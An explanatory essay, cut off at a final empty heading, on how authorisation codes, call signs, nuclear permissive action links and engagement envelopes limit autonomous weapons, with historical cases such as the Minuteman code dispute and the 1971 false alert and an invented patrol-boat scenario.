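# Authorisation codes and call signs as limits on autonomous weapons

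## What authorisation codes and call signs do

Armed forces use authorisation codes and call signs to control who may use force, and against whom. An authorisation code is a pre-agreed message or digital token that is required before a weapon may take a specified action. A call sign is a standard name or signal that a unit, vessel or aircraft uses to identify itself over a communications channel. For most of their history, people did the checking. For example, an officer compared a message with a sealed card, or a radio operator asked an unknown ship for its name. With an autonomous weapon, software does the checking. It allows an action if the code is valid and blocks it if the code is missing, wrong or out of date.

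The central dispute is whether requiring an authorisation code prevents a conflict from escalating. One view is that it does, because the weapon is held back until a person chooses to proceed. The other is that it only hides the escalation, because each step towards a wider war can carry a valid code and look routine.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. This is close to the US Department of Defense's 2023 definition, which Lundgren and Wood (2026) treat as the standard one in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Department's definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as they need no further input to fire.

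*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how an autonomous weapon selects and strikes a target. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or radar signature. The software compares the readings with a general "target profile", such as that of a type of military vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. The person who activated the weapon therefore cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when or where. This process does not require artificial intelligence. Landmines and the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles count as autonomous weapons, but a missile that only steers itself, or that locks on to a target a person has already picked, does not.

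States have argued for more than a decade over how to define autonomous weapons, because the definition decides which weapons a treaty would cover. British doctrine of 2017 reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a definition so narrow that Britain could say it had no such weapons. The American definition is too broad in that, as Lundgren and Wood note, it includes trained combat dogs if read literally, though it also excludes a weapon that is temporarily malfunctioning.

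In July 2026, Tan wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) that the term still had no agreed meaning. Six weeks later, 128 countries agreed on a text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). It covers systems that can recognise, choose and attack a target with deadly effect without human intervention. Lundgren and Wood think this is also too broad, because it would cover a weapon built only to destroy equipment if the debris could kill someone. The text is not a treaty, and the talks continue under a UN agreement, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November, a review conference of the convention gave experts two years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding one, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

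For codes, the most important issue in this dispute is how much weight to give prior permission. The experts' draft, the GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), classifies a weapon as a lethal autonomous weapon system even if a human operator has set its target parameters. When Turkey joined the consensus in 2026, it said, according to a UN transcript, that it reads the text as not ruling out autonomous functions, such as self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. The two positions are compatible because the draft covers how weapons are classified, while Turkey's statement concerns the functions they may perform.

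A code entered before launch leaves an autonomous weapon autonomous, however strong the encryption. If the weapon must instead wait until a person has looked at a particular target and sent a code for that one shot, a person has intervened, and the weapon falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon for that shot.

### Who is speaking, what the weapon may do, who is out there

People use codes to answer three separate questions, and much confusion comes from mistaking the answer to one for the answer to another.

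Authentication means checking that a message comes from someone entitled to send it and that nobody has altered it on the way. For example, a ship's radio operator who hears an order to turn back may read out two letters and ask for the matching reply from that day's code card, which a caller without the card cannot give.

Authorisation determines what the weapon may do. A missile crew can have a genuine order to prepare for launch and still lack the code that unlocks the missile. Permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, rely on this separation between order and code. In an autonomous weapon, the equivalent is the permission state, the set of actions that the software may execute at a given moment without new human input. A valid code enlarges that set, which shrinks again when the code expires or is withdrawn.

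Codes and call signs help identify who is out there. In a system called identification friend or foe, an air-defence radar can send a coded electronic challenge to an approaching aircraft, whose transponder sends back a coded reply. A valid reply identifies the aircraft as friendly, but silence proves very little, because the aircraft may be an enemy, an airliner without the equipment, or a friend with a broken transponder. Call signs are weaker evidence of identity because anyone with a radio can say one. They are good evidence only when backed by some form of authentication.

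An order to fire can pass the authentication check and fall within the permission state even when the target is a ferry. The attack would be a disaster even though the code had worked as its designers intended. A weapon may also have identified an enemy warship beyond doubt without having permission to attack it.

The gap is widest when the code is issued early. The ICRC reads the law of war as requiring commanders to judge in advance whether every strike an autonomous weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active. A code issued at launch thus approves a range of possible attacks before anyone has seen any of them. This range, called the engagement envelope, consists of the target types, area, time and number of attacks that a commander has approved. Forces may add a weapons control status, a standing order on how certain a unit must be about a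 target before it fires.

### What happens if the human does nothing

Military writers describe human control as in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. These terms are vague unless one specifies what happens when the person does not respond.

If the operator is asleep, a weapon with a human in the loop does not fire, because it needs the operator's approval. A weapon with a human on the loop does fire, because it needs no approval and the operator is not awake to stop it. A weapon with a human out of the loop also fires, and would do so even if the operator were awake, because nobody has the means or the time to stop it.

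Most autonomous weapons now in service have a human on the loop. The ICRC finds that operators supervise almost all of them in real time, and that those who run close-in defence guns can cancel or suspend an attack. Mines are an old and notorious example of a weapon with the human out of the loop. A weapon that always waits for a person to approve the specific target is not autonomous in the sense used above. However, a definition by the philosophers Taddeo and Blanchard, which Lundgren and Wood criticise on other grounds, allows for autonomous weapons with a human in, on or out of the loop.

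These positions can change when a radio link breaks. If the link to a supervised weapon fails, the supervisor can no longer stop it, so a human on the loop becomes a human out of the loop without anyone having decided on the change. If the weapon needs approval for each shot, the same failure leaves it unable to fire.

A code with a period of validity falls in between. An officer might study the situation, send a code valid for an hour, and then lose contact with the weapon. The officer was in the loop when sending the code, but for the rest of the hour the weapon can act without further word from the officer.

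### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. This definition follows *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. The thresholds are subjective and sometimes shift, so one navy may cross one that only the other navy recognises.

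In deliberate escalation, a state knowingly crosses a threshold to gain an advantage or send a signal. Germany did so in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to strangle the British war economy.

Inadvertent escalation also starts with an intended act, but those who order the act do not realise that the other side will see it as a serious escalation. In late 1950 UN forces advanced into North Korea. Those in charge had dismissed the possibility of Chinese intervention. Chinese leaders found the advance unacceptably threatening and sent in their army, and the war went on for two more years.

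Accidental escalation begins with an event that leaders did not intend, such as a navigation error, a mechanical failure, or a unit that misunderstands or ignores its orders. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

RAND separates the kinds of escalation because they call for different remedies. A state can deter an enemy from escalating deliberately. Deterrence does not work against inadvertent escalation, because the enemy does not know it is escalating, so each side has to make its thresholds known. To prevent accidents, a state has to manage its own forces through sound equipment, training, rules of engagement, and good command and control (the people, rules and communications through which a commander directs forces and weapons). These remedies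 can conflict, since measures meant to deter an enemy may make accidents more likely.

Authorisation codes are a tool for managing forces. They can keep a weapon at the front within its commander's intent. But a commander cannot learn from them where the adversary's threshold lies, so in a case like Korea, forces could have crossed that threshold even if every order had carried a valid code.

Real crises can mix accidents with deliberate decisions. After bombs fell on London by accident, Britain chose to raid Berlin. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, cautions that wars have rarely broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This claim is about whole wars, so accidents may still set off crises, but it suggests that someone with authority usually approved escalation at some point between the first mistake and the war.

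### An invented case: the patrol boat

The following case is invented. A coastal state keeps an armed uncrewed patrol boat near a strait that it and a neighbour both claim. The boat carries radar, cameras, a radio with recorded warnings, a heavy machine gun and a few short-range missiles. Its software can select and attack targets without further human action. An officer ashore supervises it over a satellite link. The link drops several times a day, for anything from a minute to half an hour, and nobody ashore can immediately tell whether the cause is weather or jamming. Tankers, ferries and fishing boats pass through the patrol area, some with their identification transponders off. The neighbour's navy operates in the same water and does not accept the boundary the boat guards.

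Delegates in Geneva have worked on comparable scenarios in workshops that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists for 2026. The scenarios come from a collection that covers land, sea and air. The patrol boat is a harder case than most current uses of autonomous weapons because it moves among ferries. According to the ICRC, forces use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out, and many of the weapons are fixed in place.

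| What the boat might do | Could it need a code? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Track a contact and report it | No | The officer ashore needs the information whatever happens next |
| Steer clear of other vessels | No | The duty to avoid collisions does not wait for permission |
| Hail a vessel and give its own call sign | No | Silence leaves the other crew guessing |
| Follow a vessel closely or block its path | Yes | The other crew may take it for the start of an attack |
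| Cross the disputed line | Yes | The neighbour may regard it as a significant step |
| Jam a vessel's radio or radar | Yes | It interferes with another state's forces and possibly with civilian traffic |
| Fire warning shots | Yes | Weapons are now in use, and a shot can miss its mark |
| Fire at a vessel | Yes | People may die, and no later order can undo it |
| Shoot down an incoming missile | Possibly, with a code issued before the patrol | There may be only seconds to act |
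| Stop firing or turn for home on its own | No | A missing code should never keep a weapon firing |
| Obey a recall code sent from outside | The order itself needs authentication | An adversary could otherwise send the boat home |

A report can still do harm, even though reporting is marked "no". According to RAND, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin spent hours in August 1964 defending themselves against North Vietnamese attacks that never took place. The United States responded with air strikes, and Congress authorised the president to use force in defence of South Vietnam. If the patrol boat reports a fishing boat as an attacker by mistake, the officer who holds the codes will base the decision on that mistake, even if every later check is done correctly.

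Incoming missiles are the difficult case. If the officer has to approve each interception, the state could lose its boat when the link drops. Pre-delegation, which is permission given in advance to use force under stated conditions without asking again, removes that danger. But the boat might then open fire during one of the half-hours when nobody ashore can see its target.

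## What nuclear release codes have shown

Nuclear forces have used codes to limit weapons for longer than anyone else. The American record, which goes back to the 1950s, is the easiest to study because the government has released many of the orders, manuals and internal histories. Much of it concerns the tension between keeping control of a weapon and making sure it will work in a war.

### How a permissive action link works

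A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. It keeps a gap in the electrical circuits that arm the weapon and closes the gap only after someone enters the right number. A design of 1961 placed a small coded receiver deep in the bomb, where nobody could reach it without taking the bomb apart, and ran a cable from it to a socket on the outside. The steps are roughly these:

1. A headquarters keeps the number, away from the unit that guards the weapon.
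2. When someone with the authority decides to release the weapon, the headquarters sends the unit an order and the number.
3. The unit checks that the order is genuine.
4. A member of the unit plugs a portable device into the weapon and enters the number. On some aircraft the crew can do this from the cockpit.
5. If the number is right, the receiver closes the gap and the crew can arm the weapon. A missile's warhead still will not explode until its sensors have detected a real flight, with strong acceleration, free fall and then deceleration.

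The first locks on nuclear weapons took codes of three or four digits, and later ones took six or twelve. Later models also disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. A thief might wire around the lock, so designers buried it deeper in the weapon and wrapped it in a skin that ruins the weapon if anyone cuts through. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, still describes these locks as a way to delay unauthorised acts, and lists them alongside security, operating procedures and safety rules.

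### Why Kennedy ordered the locks

Around 1960, some allied air forces in Europe kept aircraft on the runway loaded with American nuclear weapons. According to a much-repeated account, American inspectors found a German or Turkish pilot in the cockpit of one. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist with the inspectors, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

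President Kennedy halted further deliveries of nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research organisation that publishes declassified documents. On 6 June 1962 he signed the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which committed the United States to fitting locks to all the nuclear weapons it had sent or would send to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces were to use them. The whole programme was expected to cost about $23 million, with the last lock in place by August 1964.

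A memo by Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, accompanied the order and listed four things a lock might do, from easiest to hardest. It could stop a single deranged person, satisfy the law and politicians that the United States was in control, prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or in battle, or make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it by force. Wiesner thought existing measures already went some way towards the first aim. The last was impossible until someone developed a weapon that would destroy itself if a thief tampered with it.

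The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, argues that the locks were meant for weapons that an enemy might capture or an ally might misuse, and had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. Wiesner's list also includes misuse by American forces. But Bellovin is right about where the danger seemed greatest. The 1962 order covered weapons in and around Europe but not the missile silos in the United States.

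The American military had its own reason to accept the locks. It wanted nuclear shells and mines close to the West German border, where an invading army might overrun them early in a war. As Bellovin explains, a lock made this risk tolerable because neither the invader nor a desperate junior officer could use the weapon without the code. The lock made each weapon safer, but it also helped to put weapons in more exposed places. A lock might likewise lead a government to send an armed patrol boat into a disputed strait when it would otherwise have kept the boat in port.

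How much the lock restricts the weapon's use also depends on who holds the code. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold it. If circumstances required, a headquarters could give the code to the American officer guarding the weapon in the field. This would restore the arrangement that existed before the lock, without any engineering work.

### Codes that unlock and codes that identify

A code that authenticates an order is different from one that unlocks a weapon. The codes that an American president carries prove that the caller is the president, but they do not unlock any weapon. A thief who had the code for unlocking a bomb could do so without any order.

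A launcher can have its own lock. The Department of Defense manual lists one coded system for the bombs and cruise missiles on aircraft and another that must receive a code before a land-based missile can launch. A permissive action link stays with the warhead, but Bellovin points out that a lock on the missile does not protect a warhead that someone has removed.

NATO added a check on the order itself for American weapons that an allied force would deliver. The allied unit received its order through NATO commanders, and the American unit guarding the weapon received a separate one through American commanders. The guards handed the weapon over only after a valid order had arrived by both routes, so an impostor would have had to deceive both chains of command.

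### Bombers that turned back, and the always/never conflict

Strategic Air Command ran America's long-range bombers and land-based nuclear missiles during the Cold War. It applied a rule called positive control to its bombers. On warning of an attack, they could take off and fly towards their targets as far as a set point outside Soviet territory. Each crew had to turn back there unless it had received a valid order to go on. The command could keep its aircraft from being destroyed on the ground without committing the country to war, and a crew whose radio failed would go home.

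Under a recall order, unlike positive control, a crew that misses the message flies on. Around 1960 the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told the commander to warn the crews of any retaliatory strike that they might be recalled before reaching the target area. If the satellite link dropped near the disputed line, the patrol boat would turn back under positive control but would cross if only a recall code restrained it.

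Positive control favours caution, but it can also stop a genuine order from getting through. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this conflict the "always/never" dilemma. As the defence website War on the Rocks puts it, nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch without a legal order. Each extra check makes a wrongful launch less likely but adds another part that can fail. If a genuine order must pass three independent checks that each work 98 times in 100, it gets through only about 94 times in 100. An enemy can make the odds far worse by attacking the radio stations or killing the few people who hold the codes.

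An article in War on the Rocks on limited nuclear strikes argues that American safeguards concentrate on the period before the president authorises any use. It says the danger of an unauthorised launch is greater after a first limited strike, when leaders most want to keep the war small. It also argues that no system of command can combine the flexibility that war requires with tight control of nuclear weapons.

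### The Minuteman dispute

The Minuteman is a nuclear missile that the US Air Force keeps in underground silos. The missiles would respond to the launch crew's keys only after a panel in the crew's underground launch centre had sent them an enabling code. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who later founded Global Zero, a movement for nuclear disarmament, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had set this code to eight zeros. In his account, the Air Force worried more about a delay in launching than about an unauthorised launch.

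Press reports claimed that the launch code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros from 1962 to 1977, and the House Armed Services Committee asked whether the reports were true. The Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros had never enabled a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with Air Force documents. A technical manual from June 1973 shows the panel's eight code switches at zero and gives this as their setting "under normal conditions", which leaves open what the crew would have dialled in a war. The launch checklist is better evidence, because it has a step for turning a switch to "enable" but none for entering a code. A step for entering a code first appears in the March 1978 manual. Blair adds that he and thousands of other former crew members could confirm that the switches stayed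 at zero during the launch procedure.

The most telling document is Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes. The command wanted to let one of the two crew members sleep during a shift. To do so safely, it first had to end each launch centre's ability to launch on its own, "by removing the launch enable code" from the centre. It then installed a new panel, after which crews received the code only in the message ordering a launch.

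The official history makes the argument over the digits much less important. If the Air Force had to remove the code from the launch centres in 1977, the crews had the code until then, along with the missiles and the keys. It could not have stopped them from launching, whether it was eight zeros or something harder to guess. The Air Force's denial, as quoted in the press and by Blair, does not address this.

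Until 1977 the main safeguard against unauthorised launch was the rule that two people must always watch each other. According to Blair, crews had been sleeping on shift and the Air Force had tolerated it. A code would not have protected against faulty equipment. In the 1962 crew checklist, one alarm meant that about half the conditions for launch had been met and that one more error or malfunction could start a countdown.

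### The false alert of 20 February 1971

The Emergency Broadcast System existed to warn Americans of a nuclear attack and to put the president on the air. It released no weapons, but it relied on code words much as the nuclear forces did. Every three months each station received a sealed envelope containing the words for each day. If an alert with the right word came over the news agencies' teleprinters, most stations had to leave the air, and selected ones had to broadcast a warning.

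The warning centre in Colorado sent a test every Saturday morning. On 20 February 1971 a clerk with 15 years' service there picked up the wrong punched tape and sent the message for a real emergency instead. The message carried the correct code word for the day, "hatefulness". At Channel 44 in Chicago, according to a first-hand account on the Goethe-Institut's website, staff opened the envelope to check the word, found that it matched, and began looking for the announcement they were to read before going off the air.

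WGN, the main emergency station for Chicago, followed the procedure exactly. The false alert, which carried a valid code word, finished printing at 8:36 local time. Staff matched the code word at 8:38, checked it again with the transmitter engineer at 8:40, and began the emergency broadcast at 8:44. They stopped two minutes later, when a news agency reported that the alert was a mistake. The first official cancellation lacked its code word, and a properly coded one did not reach the station until 9:13.

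Most stations carried on as normal. Many staff were suspicious because the alert had come at exactly the time of the weekly test. In New York, they noticed that the bells meant to accompany a real alert were silent and the ABC network was carrying no emergency reports. In Washington, nothing had come over the direct line from the White House. According to the WTIC Alumni Site, WTIC in Connecticut also checked and kept to its normal programmes. At some stations, nobody saw the alert until the cancellation had also arrived.

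The code word correctly confirmed that the message came from the warning centre, but it could not show whether missiles were on the way. WGN's second check did not help because it tested the same word. The stations that avoided the mistake did so by looking for other signs of an attack. Their doubts would also have delayed a real warning. The chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee complained that the tests had become so routine that stations ignored a possible catastrophe. Executives at one New York station said they might have gone ahead if the alert had come during something like the Cuban missile crisis.

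Within a week the broadcasting regulator required news agencies to confirm each alert with other government sources before passing it on. Previously they had passed alerts on automatically. The warning centre moved the tape for a real alert to a separate drawer.

### Authority moved below the president

President Eisenhower addressed the "always" side of the always/never conflict. In the mid-1950s he gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States, and an authorisation of 22 May 1957 went further. State Department and Pentagon officials then drafted detailed instructions. Eisenhower was reviewing them by June 1958, and revisions continued until May 1960. According to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001), the instructions allowed a few senior commanders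 to respond to a major attack with nuclear weapons if there was no time or no means to reach the president. These commanders included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. The permission lapsed as soon as they could reach the president or a successor.

Eisenhower worked to keep the permission narrow. He had officials rewrite vague passages so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He objected that giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". Only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to no one. This secrecy also hid the decision from allied governments. The secretary of state feared that they might try to restrict the weapons or expel American forces.

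The instructions were still broad. They covered a major assault on large American forces abroad and mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attack. As Burr points out, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war if Soviet-led forces had overrun American troops in West Germany using only tanks and infantry.

Eisenhower had approved an exception for a catastrophe, but in the Pacific unreliable radio brought it into effect every day. Headquarters in Hawaii regularly lost contact with Washington for part of the day, and during that time the commander there, Admiral Harry Felt, held the authority to use nuclear weapons. He passed this authority on to the next level of command under similar conditions, and some of the ships and bases at that level regularly lost contact with Hawaii.

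Nobody used a nuclear weapon under these instructions, so the record cannot show how dangerous they were. Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, argues that states endanger stability when they delegate nuclear use to lower commanders early in a crisis. But the National Security Archive finds that presidents issued the instructions partly to reduce the danger of an all-out nuclear exchange, and that they tried to prevent impulsive use except in defence, for instance against incoming bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reports that documents suggest Kennedy and Johnson continued the practice after Eisenhower, and that unnamed sources said in 1998 that parts of it still existed.

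### What carries over to autonomous weapons

A code restrains a weapon only if the weapon and its crew do not already have it. If the patrol boat's computer stores the code for firing its missiles and its software can enter the code by itself, the boat is like a Minuteman launch centre before 1977. Engineers could truthfully report that firing requires a code, but nobody outside the boat would have to act before it fired.

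The 1971 alert applies even more closely, because an autonomous weapon checks codes as WGN did, by comparing the message with a stored value and proceeding if they match. A person at another station might wonder why the bells were silent, but software checks for a second sign only if its designers have programmed it to. The patrol boat's designers could require evidence from a separate sensor, as well as a valid code, before the boat fires at a vessel.

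Admiral Felt's radio trouble resembles the trouble with the boat's satellite link. If contact is lost several times a day, permission that takes effect when contact is lost becomes the normal way of working, even if it may look like an emergency measure on paper. An enemy can also trigger that permission by jamming the signal.

Other parts of the nuclear experience apply poorly to drones, because nuclear weapons are few, closely guarded and rarely readied for use. No state has used one in war since 1945. Nuclear locks have therefore hardly been tested at accepting the right orders and refusing the wrong ones many times a day, as locks on drones would have to do. Even a very good check will sometimes fail at that scale. If 1,000 drones each asked for approval ten times a day, and the check wrongly granted one request in 100,000, the fleet would average one wrongful approval every ten days,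 though each would do far less harm than a nuclear explosion.

Capture is also a different problem for drones, because an army that uses cheap drones expects to lose them, whereas it would do almost anything to recover a lost nuclear weapon. The enemy will take the wreckage apart, and could extract a code shared by the whole fleet from the first drone it captures. Wiesner had already mentioned using different numbers for different weapons. Separate codes matter more for drones but are harder to manage, since a fleet may have thousands of drones, and the codes also need to expire or be revocable.

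A nuclear force that might fail to fire is a weaker deterrent, so its commanders care a great deal that weapons always fire when ordered. If a single drone fails to fire because its code did not arrive, its owner loses a drone at worst. For cheap attack weapons, commanders can therefore give priority to preventing unauthorised firing. The argument is weaker for a gun that protects a ship's crew from missiles, or for a fleet of weapons that an enemy could stop from firing all at once by jamming.

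### What states have agreed about nuclear release

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022, which also covered the actions critical to informing and executing that decision.

A president who ordered a launch because software had wrongly reported an attack would still have made the decision, as the Lima statement requires. Crawford (2026), in *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct*, describes several ways this could happen. An attacker might feed false signals to radars and satellites, an AI system might work from corrupted data, or officials might trust its results too much.

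Neither commitment is a treaty. Crawford, a professor of law at the University of Sydney, found that as of March 2026 no treaty mentioned nuclear command and control by name, although general rules such as the law of war apply to it. In some nuclear states a single leader can order a launch, while in others at least two senior officials must agree. Crawford thinks a treaty is unlikely and proposes a voluntary code of conduct with 15 rules, modelled on an existing code for missiles. The Lima statement and the 2022 commitment cover only nuclear weapons, so neither would apply to the patrol boat.

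## Setting limits before launch

A nuclear weapon's code determines only whether the crew may use it, because planners have usually chosen the target already. An autonomous weapon picks its own targets after launch, so a code that merely switched it on would leave most of the decision open. The commander has to send limits along with the code, written so that software can test each one against sensor data. A naval officer can follow an instruction such as "Protect the strait without starting a war", but someone has to turn it into distances, times and types of ship before a computer can use it.

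### Hold, tight and free

Air defence units already have a compact way to pass on a commander's intent, called the weapons control status. Its three settings appear in *Machines Under Command*, an article in The American Mind, a magazine published by the Claremont Institute, a conservative American think tank. Under weapons hold, a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under weapons tight, it may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile. Under weapons free, it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly.

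The main difference between weapons tight and weapons free is that only weapons free allows fire on a contact that nobody can identify. Read literally, weapons free would also allow fire on every neutral ferry in the patrol boat's strait, since a neutral ferry is not a friendly vessel. Human crews avoid this because they also follow other rules and know what a ferry is.

The 2026 article proposes that the US military put autonomous weapons under the same three settings. The settings a commander may choose would depend on how hard it is to tell targets apart. In a declared war zone in the Taiwan Strait, where the article assumes few civilian ships and large, distinctive warships, the commander could choose weapons free or weapons tight. In downtown Tehran, where fighters and civilians share the streets, the weapon would be on hold and a person would approve each attack. The scheme's main attraction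 is that a specific officer is responsible for each setting, so if a weapon kills civilians under the wrong one, investigators can start with the officer who chose it.

In the easy case, the assumption about civilian ships holds only after they have left the Taiwan Strait, which is a busy shipping lane in peacetime. They may still be there in the first hours of a war, when a commander would most want a permissive setting. The hard case has a gap too, because weapons hold, as the article defines it, allows a unit to fire in self-defence without an order. A soldier has some idea of what self-defence means, but an autonomous weapon would need a rule for it, and a loose rule would let the weapon fire in Tehran without anyone's approval.

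### What "positively identified" means to software

A gunner who may fire only at positively identified enemies relies on many cues that nobody has listed, such as when the ferry normally passes or the tone of a voice on the radio. Navies also train crews to look for particular signs. If an aircraft's radar stops sweeping the sky and starts following one ship, a missile launch may be close. Software can check for that sign if someone has specified which radar pulses count and how long they must continue. For most other judgements, it needs a threshold, usually a minimum confidence score.

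*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes a ground robot whose software reports 95 per cent confidence that an enemy truck is ahead. The score measures how well the object fits the model the software learnt in training. A commander can reasonably rely on the score in normal light and among familiar objects. In fog, however, the software may classify every vehicle as a truck. An enemy might also use cardboard wheels to fool it into reporting the same 95 per cent confidence.

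Even when software's error rates are known, the reliability of its identifications depends on the mix of vessels it meets. Suppose the patrol boat's software recognises 95 of every 100 missile boats and mistakes one in every 100 other vessels for a missile boat. In a month of peace it meets 1,000 vessels, of which two are missile boats. On average it will flag about two missile boats and ten other vessels, so a "positive identification" will be right about one time in six. In a war that has driven merchant ships away, it might meet ten vessels, eight of them missile boats, and almost every identification would be right.

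This arithmetic supports The American Mind's idea that the setting should depend on the surroundings, and it means a commander cannot use the same threshold on every patrol. Raising the threshold would spare more ferries, but the boat would miss more real attackers or recognise them later. Engineers who design self-defence systems for warships face the same trade-off. The system has to detect an incoming missile quickly, but radar noise also produces false tracks, where no object exists. One US Navy system estimates how often false tracks are appearing and grades the quality of each track to limit false engagements.

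### The parts of an engagement envelope

The engagement envelope contains the limits that a weapons control status does not cover. Armed forces already write down most of these limits for human units. *Programming Systems Like Soldiers* (Lieber Institute, 2022), by the Norwegian military law scholar Camilla Cooper, argues that engineers could build these controls into autonomous weapons.

Forces keep lists of the types of target they may attack, sensitive targets they may attack only with restrictions, and protected sites, such as hospitals, that they may not attack. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) considers letting autonomous weapons attack only unmistakable military equipment, such as air defence systems and tracked vehicles, but finds this too restrictive. Deveraux prefers to forbid certain targets, which might include people and wheeled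 vehicles that resemble civilian ones, and leave the rest to the commander. The choice matters a great deal with software, because a weapon restricted to a list of permitted targets would not attack a type of vehicle that nobody thought to list, while one given only a list of forbidden targets could.

Limiting the area where a weapon can operate can reduce its need to identify targets. In 2018 the United States described to UN delegates a weapon that could operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex. Because the whole complex is a military objective, using such a weapon would be similar to firing artillery at it. Few areas at sea are as clear-cut. A boundary at sea also works only if the boat calculates its position correctly, and an enemy can use false satellite navigation signals to move the boat across the line without its software detecting the error.

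Time limits help prevent a weapon from acting on an outdated judgement about a target. In the Lieber Institute's example, a bridge may be a lawful target while enemy forces are about to cross it, but may not be if it is far from any current or expected fighting. Deveraux proposes that planners also limit how long a weapon may operate without human contact. A boat on a four-hour patrol might then have to stop using force after ten minutes without contact.

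A cap on the number of attacks limits how often a weapon can repeat a mistake. A person who has just fired on a ferry will usually realise it and stop. If a boat's software mistakes the ferry for a missile boat because its description of missile boats is faulty, the boat will fire on the next ferry too, as will every other boat with the same software. With a cap of two attacks, each boat can make the mistake at most twice before it needs new permission. In 2023 the UN expert group on autonomous weapons said that states should set limits on scale, as well as on duration and area.

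Planners can mark hospitals and ports on a map, but ferries and swimmers move. To estimate the danger to them, forces measure the distance between a target and the nearest person or object that is not a target. The shorter the distance, the more senior the officer who has to approve the attack. The Lieber Institute suggests limiting autonomous weapons to attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is zero or very low. The software would then never have to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, a judgement that the law leaves largely to commanders.

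Every envelope also needs conditions for cancelling an attack. In the Lieber Institute's proposal, the weapon cancels an attack if unidentified people appear within the radius its ammunition affects. It should also stop if its target surrenders, which is harder to detect. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Deveraux quotes, doubts that robots can reliably recognise when people on land are surrendering, but concedes that in several other types of warfare the conventions of surrender are clear enough for a machine to recognise.

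American policy already requires some of this. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires them to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. According to Deveraux, a weapon that cannot do this must get new guidance from a person, return to base or destroy itself. The required proof became weaker in 2023. CNAS (2023) pointed out that testing previously had to "ensure" that weapons met the directive's standards, but now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do.

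### Doctrine statements on Aegis warships

Warships have stored conditions of this kind in their computers for decades. Kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 first prompted the American military to automate parts of its larger weapon systems, especially air defence, according to CNAS (2021). The best-known result is Aegis, which links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as designed to cover everything "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets.

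Aegis crews express their captain's intent in doctrine statements, which are if-then rules. The "if" part lists things the ship can measure, such as a contact's speed, height, distance and course, its position relative to borders and airways, and its reply to an identification challenge. The "then" part sets the response, such as labelling the contact, alerting an operator or firing. In an invented example, if a contact is within 15 miles, below 300 feet, faster than 500 knots and closing on the ship, and has given no friendly reply, the system engages it. Crews can prepare statements in advance and switch them on when the threat calls for them. In the most automatic mode, called auto-special, the system fires at any contact that meets the active statement unless a person stops it.

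A rule for objects that skim the waves at 500 knots towards a warship works because very few innocent objects, and no airliners, behave that way. The patrol boat has more difficulty telling threats from innocent vessels, since a fast ferry and a missile boat can have much the same size, speed and course. Doctrine statements show that a machine can apply a commander's conditions quickly, but it does not follow that anyone can write good conditions for a crowded strait.

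Aegis also has a crew on board. Paul Scharre, an American analyst of autonomous weapons, says in the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre* that people wrongly cite Aegis as proof that militaries already accept weapons that search for targets unsupervised. He says the equivalent would be to put Aegis into full auto-special, turn the ship towards enemy territory and have everyone get off. The patrol boat is close to that situation whenever its link is down.

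### Consent given in advance

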